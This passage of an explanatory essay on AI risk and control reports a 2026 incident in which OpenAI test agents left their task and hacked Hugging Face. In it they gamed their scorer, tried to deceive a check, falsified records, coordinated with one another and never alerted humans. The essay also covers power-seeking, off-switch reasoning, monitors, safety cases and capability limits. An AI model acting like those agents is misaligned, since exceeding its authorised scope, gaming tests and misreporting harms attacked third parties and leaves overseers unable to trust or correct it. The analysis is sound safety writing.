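The set-up was careless too. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models ran with reduced safeguards. They shared equipment that let them find each other, and some had enough computing time to run for days. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why the agents accepted instructions from strangers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the main model was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. These conditions help explain how the agents got out and make the incident less representative of products on sale, but they don't explain why the agents continued after noting that they had no permission.

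The best explanation for that is that the agents had the wrong goal. They were supposed to solve a security problem, but they tried to get a passing score instead. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task in the test. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, so they spent days trying to use deception to pass a check that OpenAI had never set up. This looks like reward misspecification in a highly capable system, which is what one would expect from training that rewards scores.

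Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that training caused the behaviour. METR's agreement with the company excluded the question, and The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. OpenAI accepts part of the diagnosis, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

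The evidence from other companies is thinner. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's account of Anthropic's disclosure describes three breached organisations and misconfigured evaluations, which suggests a careless set-up. If testers mistakenly connect a practice exercise to the real internet, and a model attacks a real company while treating it as part of the exercise, the testers are at fault. The model's behaviour would be more worrying if it detected that the company was real and continued the attack. For Meta, knowing only that a hack happened isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

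### Why power is useful for almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Bostrom argued in 2012 that an agent could better achieve almost any final goal by staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even if it doesn't fear death, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because then it couldn't fetch the coffee.

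Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in 2021. In a simple case, an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst. Being switched off ranks first in 6 of them, so the other 18, or three quarters, give the agent a reason to stay on. That proportion rises as staying on gives the agent more outcomes to choose from.

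LeCun rejects the idea that intelligent machines would want to dominate anyone. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people and other social animals evolved a drive to dominate, and that intelligence alone does not produce one. This is probably true, and it is a good answer to films in which robots resent their masters. But Bostrom and Russell's argument does not depend on malice or a drive to dominate, since the coffee robot is only trying to finish its job.

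Thorstad's objection is more serious. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve its goals.
- The agent will therefore pursue power.
- It will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise decline power when gaining it would conflict too much with its other goals. Turner's theorem doesn't rule this out. It treats possible goals as if training picked one at random, and it shows only that staying on is useful, which is a much weaker claim than that taking over the world is useful.

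Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it is much use for prediction, since one often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Control of a bank is more useful to an agent that needs to hire people, and control of a laboratory to one that needs a new material. He thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Such an agent could have both the bank and the laboratory, so its goal matters less. If he is right, the harmless behaviour of weak systems is limited evidence about how very powerful ones would behave.

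The July agents fit the theory in one respect, which is that many wanted access because it might be useful for something. Of the 100 that METR examined, 66 gave a general interest in credentials or shared equipment as a reason for joining, often without a clear idea of how these would help.

Their attitude to staying in operation is more surprising. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. Some had already concluded that they were going to fail, and one reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". That is consistent with Russell's example, in which survival matters only as a means, so a robot that can't fetch the coffee has no reason to protect itself. But it counts against any simple prediction that capable agents will try to keep themselves running. It also suggests a danger that Russell's example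 doesn't, which is that a group of agents may pursue a shared aim even when any one of them is easy to switch off.

### Will people correct the systems in time?

Most technologies become safer because people learn from accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this when they expect people to keep control of AI. Swoboda and colleagues call a popular version of this reasoning the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". Carlsmith also gives it considerable weight. He expected that AI systems would cause increasingly serious incidents, perhaps by stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and that people would contain each one and respond with recalls, laws and treaties. Nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have so far refrained from cloning people.

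Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison fails because developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but then have to rely on those methods with a system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, they argue, nobody will be left to learn from the accident. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch. The probe comparison is strongest if AI ability jumps suddenly. If ability grows in small steps, each system is a fairly good guide to the next, though a capable system may still behave differently once it has a real chance of taking over.

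Carlsmith names other ways correction could fail. A cautious company may lose customers to one that skips the safety work. A system with long-term goals may behave well for years because misbehaviour isn't yet worth the risk of discovery. The finding that models act differently when they detect signs of a test makes this a little more plausible, although a model can recognise a test without a long-term plan.

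OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and wiped the system that agents had been using to communicate. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off access two days later. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked to have its credentials revoked and found that they already had been. Axios quotes the company's later admission that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

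None of the agents alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. At least 7% of the records also contained small falsifications. METR found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about deceiving people, but investigators depend on the same records.

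There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to review it. The model often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. People will correct AI systems less reliably if they need similar systems to understand the failures.

Both sides can cite this incident as evidence. As Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, people stopped the attack, the damage was limited, and OpenAI called in outside investigators and paused some of its work. But OpenAI's first correction failed within days, and the victim, rather than OpenAI, finally shut the agents out.

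### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true, so the chance that all six hold is the product of these probabilities.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning systems that understand power is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
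| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% in April 2021 and had raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. He warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers, because low and high guesses for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%.

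Yudkowsky has criticised this kind of calculation for years under the name "multiple-stage fallacy". Few people like to call anything nearly certain, so every extra premise tends to lower the product. Someone who never assigns a premise more than 80% will get at most 51% from three premises and 26% from six, whatever the subject. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A person who assigns 40% to the last step towards disempowerment may be thinking of today's world, when the estimate should be for a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false, for instance if somebody built such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

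Carlsmith agreed that these were real dangers and suggested adding a percentage point or two for the last of them. He also reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only slightly reassuring, since he already knew what answer the longer version had given. He pointed out that a short argument can also make the risk look too high by hiding how many things have to go wrong. He had two further reasons to suspect his estimate was too high. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

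The calculation is more useful for locating disagreements than for its total. Someone who thinks the agents of 2026 have nearly settled the first two premises can set both to 100%, which raises the product to about 10% even if their view on whether AI can be made safe hasn't changed. The July incident gives some reason to raise the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, since OpenAI had a strong incentive to prevent an embarrassing attack and failed.

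There is much less evidence about the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. With the first two premises at 100% and the others unchanged, raising the probability of that step from 5% to 80% raises the total from about 1% to about 20%. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars of damage to six Hurricane Katrinas. No AI incident has come near that, so estimates of this step still rest almost entirely on argument.

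## What it would mean to make general AI safe

Carlsmith's estimate depends partly on how much harder it is to build a safe system than an unsafe one, and that depends on what counts as safe. People in the debate use the word to mean at least four things: that somebody has proved a system can't do harm, that its design gives it no reason to, that tests have found no unacceptable risks, or that it is too weak to do much damage. A model can pass every test its developer runs without anyone having proved that it can't do harm, so people who disagree about whether safe AI is possible are often applying different standards.

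### A program that judges every program

The best-known argument that safety cannot be proved comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), published in a journal in 2021. They argue by contradiction, supposing that a checker could always correctly determine whether running any given program on a given input will harm people. They even assume a perfect definition of harm.

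1. Suppose the perfect checker exists.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that runs T sealed off from the world and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful if T stops, and harmless if T runs forever.
4. By examining the new program, the checker would therefore reveal whether T stops, whatever T is.
5. Turing proved in 1936 that nothing can do this for every T, so the perfect checker does not exist.

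For example, suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and the harmful act is opening a dam. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. The checker would have to settle that question to determine whether the dam will open.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A checker that may also answer "not sure" is still possible, and an inspector who gets that answer can refuse to run the program. The inspector doesn't need number theory to reject a program that contains an instruction to open a dam. But a cautious inspector will also reject many harmless programs, perhaps including all the useful ones.

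Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", the simple programs that write the most marks before stopping, among programs of a given size. No general method can identify them. When they wrote, the best candidate among programs with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to show that about 40 others never stop. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and mathematicians proved that the candidate was the busy beaver. People can therefore settle particular cases even where no general method exists, but this proof came 35 years after the candidate was discovered, even though the program is short enough to fit on a postcard.

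### Yampolskiy's four cars

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the wider claim that people can't have both complete control of an advanced AI and complete safety. He considers four ways a self-driving car might respond to the order "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
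- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and drives the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control of AI with the order "Disobey!", which a machine violates whether it obeys or not. The order is a paradox but hardly a danger. A soldier couldn't follow it either, and a car that ignores it and keeps driving carefully harms nobody.

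His case against delegated control is better. However wise a machine is, people lose control if it decides what is good for them. But one that simply obeys will also carry out malicious or mistaken orders. Implicit and aligned control each sacrifice some human control and some protection against bad orders. Airline passengers accept a similar bargain, but they can choose not to fly, and governments can ground the airline. People might be unable to opt out of a superintelligence's control or shut it down.

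Yampolskiy concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. No aircraft or medicine is completely safe, so his standard is very high. He is right, though, that a small risk matters if people take it repeatedly. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year becomes about 63% over a century, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. It therefore matters how small the risk is and whether it keeps falling, and an impossibility proof can't establish either. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Yudkowsky, who is not an optimist, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

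### Verifying only what one builds

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts Turing's result but points out that engineers don't have to judge arbitrary programs. They can start with a few parts whose properties they have proved, and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. There is a precedent in ordinary software. In 2009 a team in Sydney proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

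Melo and colleagues propose a filter for AI. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it always finishes. A second program, the judge, then examines the input and the output, and if it rejects the output, the system returns a harmless stock answer instead. The system therefore releases only the stock answer or outputs the judge has accepted, however the model works inside. Nobody could test every input in advance, because an input of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters, has some 10³⁰ possible values.

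The guarantee can fail when the model runs in a loop, as it does in an agent. The judge may approve a list of a company's staff, then a friendly message, then a link, even though together they make up a fraud. The loop may also never end, leaving no final result to judge. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps.

The title of the published version, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, overstates the result. If an agent is guaranteed to stop, somebody could in principle check whether it is aligned, but the check may require too much computation or show that the agent is misaligned. The check also requires a judge that captures what people value, and nobody knows how to write one.

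Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. They say formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used to schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would have to take in the state of the whole world to help with epidemics or poverty. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* similarly claims to prove that any AI expressive enough for AGI will behave in ways nobody can fully predict. Neither argument rules out proving one limited property, such as that an agent never sends data outside a company's network. But even a long list of such properties may not cover the harm that eventually happens.

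### Guarantees about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about what an AI does to the world, not just about its code. Russell and Bengio are among the co-authors. Their approach adds three things to the AI:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
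- a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification and produces a proof that others can inspect.

The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm will never happen. For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification would set a safe range, and the verifier would try to show that the chance of blood sugar leaving that range stays below some figure.

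Dalrymple and colleagues find the history of bridges encouraging. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Proving general AI safe is harder than proving a bridge safe, because engineers know fairly well which forces act on a bridge. An agent that handles a company's email could do harm by misleading a customer, leaking a secret or setting off a panic, and the world model has to cover every effect that matters to safety. A proof is also only as reliable as the model it assumes. Vafa's models of Manhattan gave valid directions from a map with nonexistent roads, and a guarantee based on that map could fail if a street closed. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once. Their method seems promising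 for an insulin pump or a power grid, but for a general agent it moves the difficulty from checking the AI to describing the world.

### Russell's uncertain machines

One could instead design a machine that has no reason to resist people. Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that developers stop giving machines fixed goals. The machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences. It would be uncertain at first what these are and would learn about them from people's behaviour.

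Suppose a robot is considering an action. It estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 to its owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −10.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, the owner allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

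The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch to its owner. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proved in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that this holds generally if the robot is uncertain about what its owner wants and the owner reliably knows.

People are not so reliable. If the owner makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, letting them decide is worth only 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 3, and the robot does better to act without asking. The robot also has no reason to defer once it is certain, even if it is wrong. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that errors in a robot's programming can remove its reason to defer in this way.

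The theory is also hard to put into practice, because it assumes a machine that calculates with explicit probabilities about human wishes, and there is no established way to train a large language model to do that. Russell has been fairly optimistic, in remarks that Yampolskiy quotes. He argues that machines can learn from a vast written and filmed record of human behaviour, and that companies have a strong motive to use it, because a robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would ruin the whole industry. That motive is weaker for harms that customers don't notice.

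### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun would put the limits into the way a machine chooses its actions. His "objective-driven" AI grew out of his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system tries out plans in its world model, scores each one against the task and a set of built-in limits, or guardrails, and carries out the one with the best score. A kitchen robot might have a guardrail that gives a terrible score to any plan in which it swings a knife near a person. Because the robot applies this guardrail every time it plans, users shouldn't be able to bypass it with a cleverly worded request, as they have often done with chatbots' limits.

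The main objection is that designers have to think of every guardrail. A limit on knives doesn't prevent accidents with boiling water, and Russell's warning applies to whatever the designers leave out. The guardrails also rely on the world model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous plan is harmless, the guardrails allow it, and a more thorough search is more likely to find plans that the model misjudges. LeCun compares the task to making jet engines safe, which took engineers decades of careful refinement. That comparison is reasonable for kitchen robots, where early mistakes are small enough to learn from.

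### Bengio's predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act, instead of a machine that pursues goals of its own. One part of it generates theories that might explain the available data. Another part answers questions by weighting the theories by their probability, so its answers remain uncertain when plausible theories conflict. If asked whether a new drug would damage the liver, it would give a probability, with no goal that depended on which answer was true.

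Scientist AI could also serve as a safeguard on other AI systems. Before an agent ran a command, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and software would block the command if that chance exceeded, say, one in 10,000. This is close to the judge that Melo and colleagues need, except that it gives a probability instead of a yes or no.

Such a predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could ask it which command an expert would type next, run the command, report the result and ask again. Companies turned chatbots into agents with much the same loop. The design is safe only as long as nobody with access to it does this. Using the predictor as a guard is more promising, because companies could keep the agents they already sell. OpenAI's agents wrote in July that Hugging Face was outside their task, so a guard that compared their commands with their instructions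 might have stopped them.

### Safe enough on the evidence

The leading companies rely largely on tests, and don't build their main products in any of these ways. A company names the capabilities it would consider dangerous and the safeguards it will add when a model reaches them. In Anthropic's 2023 scheme, as summarised by Dalrymple and colleagues, a model at level 2 shows early signs of danger, such as giving bioweapon instructions that are too unreliable to help much. A model at level 3 substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra comes from a similar scheme.

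A safety case goes further by requiring the developer to make a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several kinds. A developer can argue that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it wouldn't try even if it could. Inability is the easiest to show, but developers lose this argument as models improve. Because of its own rating, OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is too weak to be dangerous in cybersecurity.

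Tests alone give weak assurance about rare disasters. If a model behaves well in *n* independent tests that resemble real use, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The developer would therefore need around three million tests without a failure to show that the model takes a disastrous action less than once in a million tasks. A model that failed once in a million tasks and handled 100 million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day.

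Real use also differs from tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million safe miles by a self-driving car become weaker evidence if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around it. They add that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Combining safeguards helps if they fail independently. Two monitors that each miss one attack in 100 would then miss one in 10,000 together, but monitors built on similar language models may well miss the same attacks.

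Microsoft is drafting a code that would forbid AI systems to resist shutdown, avoid oversight, pursue unauthorised objectives or behave better when they suspect a test, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026). These requirements are sensible, but models that behave better when they suspect a test are a particular problem because they would appear to comply.

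### The record in 2026

Anthropic reported encouraging results in 2026. In August it said that automated researchers, AI agents assigned to alignment work, had mitigated ten targeted failures. It also rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as "low". If agents can do such work reliably, safety research may keep up with the models better than pessimists expect. But a failure can be targeted only after somebody has found it, and Anthropic gave the "low" rating to its own model.

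OpenAI's results were worse. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September because an agent had escaped a training sandbox. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

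A company with working safety tests should withhold a model after bad results, and OpenAI gave up sales to do so. The decision also means that its training methods had failed at something quite basic, keeping an agent on task, in a model it had meant to sell.

Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for this change is that a cautious company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception covers most situations in which the pledge would have mattered.

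Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

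Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and Tech Trenches accepts that some delay was probably real because a false statement there carries legal risk. Outsiders also cannot see whether Anthropic follows its new rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could check both promises.

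### A ceiling on capability

If proofs, designs and tests all leave too much doubt, developers could stop short of building the most capable systems. The idea is an old one, and Bostrom's list of ways to control a superintelligence, which Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce, includes "stunting" it with inferior hardware or data. Even Yampolskiy thought that trading some capability for some control could leave a very useful system with limited risk.

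Altman and Brockman proposed a version of this on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

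They fear wrong goals, but they also write that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This resembles Yampolskiy's objection to the car that drives to the gym, which leaves the passenger with no say even if exercise is the right choice every time. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him to be excited about.

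A limit on AI capability would help with only one of two worries that company leaders raised that month. Wang fears that self-improving AI could outpace people's ability to steer it, which a limit would address directly. Altman warned on 18 November against willingly letting AI decide humanity's direction, but people could do that for convenience even with a system no more capable than today's.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

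On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring capability by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The errors, −log *p*, are about 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is *e*^1.39, or 4, so the model did as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

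Pachocki gives approximate log-perplexities for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The other columns follow from these, assuming natural logarithms. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
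| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that surprising abilities have appeared as this number fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning. He doesn't know what will appear at 0.70, so he wants limits agreed beforehand. Limiting this number also has an advantage over limiting computing power, because capability can still grow under a computing limit as developers learn to do more with the same number of chips.

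But a safety limit has to reflect what a model can do, and perplexity misses much of that. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. Over much of that period, OpenAI's models more than doubled their score on Hendrycks's list of ten abilities. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of this progress.

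Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "harbour" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4. Another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the first model's perplexity on it is 4 and the second's is 2. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead, which removes this difference.

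With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* objects that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its private code. But if OpenAI can share the data with Microsoft, it could presumably share them with an auditor.

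Auditing would be difficult because a company close to an agreed limit would want its model to look less capable, whereas companies normally want high test scores. The company could exclude from training the kind of text that the test contains, and its model would then score worse on the test while remaining just as capable elsewhere.

### What OpenAI's proposal leaves open

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI is asking for an agreement among companies, whereas Amodei wants a law.

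They do say that permission to pass the first threshold should depend mainly on "monitorability", or how well people can follow what a model is doing. At present this relies heavily on reading the model's chain of thought, and Pachocki's example of sufficient progress is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he did not specify how to measure that progress or who would verify it. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Without an agreed test, a company under commercial pressure could declare its monitoring good enough.

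Perplexity also doesn't measure how smart AI becomes "relative to people", which is what Altman and Brockman most want to limit. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small models predicted the next token better than people did. By that measure, AI had passed people before ChatGPT came out, and nobody had lost control of it.

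## Expert disagreement and the charge of distraction

Experts disagree about the danger of AI, which makes it harder to agree on a limit. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some said nobody knew enough to give a number.

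Nobody can check such answers yet, so it matters a great deal who gave them and exactly what the question was.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 people answered the 2016 survey, 21% of those the group contacted. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 and everything that agents did in 2026.

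Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that for the latest round AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at such venues.

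The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for 2023.

The researchers' fear probably did rise between the two rounds, but a good deal less than the doubled median suggests. Suppose ten of them answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 40 and 70%. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 10%, while the mean is 18.3%. If the two people who said 10% had said 5%, the median would be 5% and the mean 17.3%. Because people tend to give round numbers, a few changed answers can double the median. The mean depends heavily on the most worried people instead. If the person at 70% went up to 95%, the mean would rise to 20.8% and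 the median would stay the same.

Neither average describes a typical researcher very well. Across all versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

### What the wording does

AI Impacts gives different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. In 2023 one group estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment within the next hundred years, and the median was again 5%. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause the outcome. Psychologists know this mistake well. Naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, and in a 1983 experiment people gave a higher probability to a deadly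 flood caused by a Californian earthquake than to a deadly flood from any cause in North America.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reprints a further question, which asks respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Someone who gives the worst outcome 10% but sees only a 60% chance that such machines will ever exist puts the overall risk from them at 6%. Respondents may also give catastrophe some probability simply because the form lists it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a similar complaint about the main question, which it says promotes the idea of an existential threat.

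Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In the first survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the latest date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 56 years apart. The gap has existed since 2016, and AI Impacts can't fully explain it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, though many of these forecasts use a less demanding definition than "every task".

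### Who answered, and how much they had thought about it

A response rate of 10 or 15% raises the suspicion that worried researchers reply more often. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the 2023 round, says the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence against the suspicion is that people who had thought about these effects "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%.

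This is a good reply to the charge that activists produced the result, but it also weakens the result as expert testimony. If people who barely remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may owe little to knowledge of AI. It may just be a small number that sounds respectable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a stated 10% as possible shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Researchers may also be repeating figures from earlier polls they have read. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models and warned that their answers probably echo published polls.

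AI Impacts argues, correctly, that the forecasts in its surveys refute the once-common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. AI Impacts itself doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable.

### Other panels, other questions

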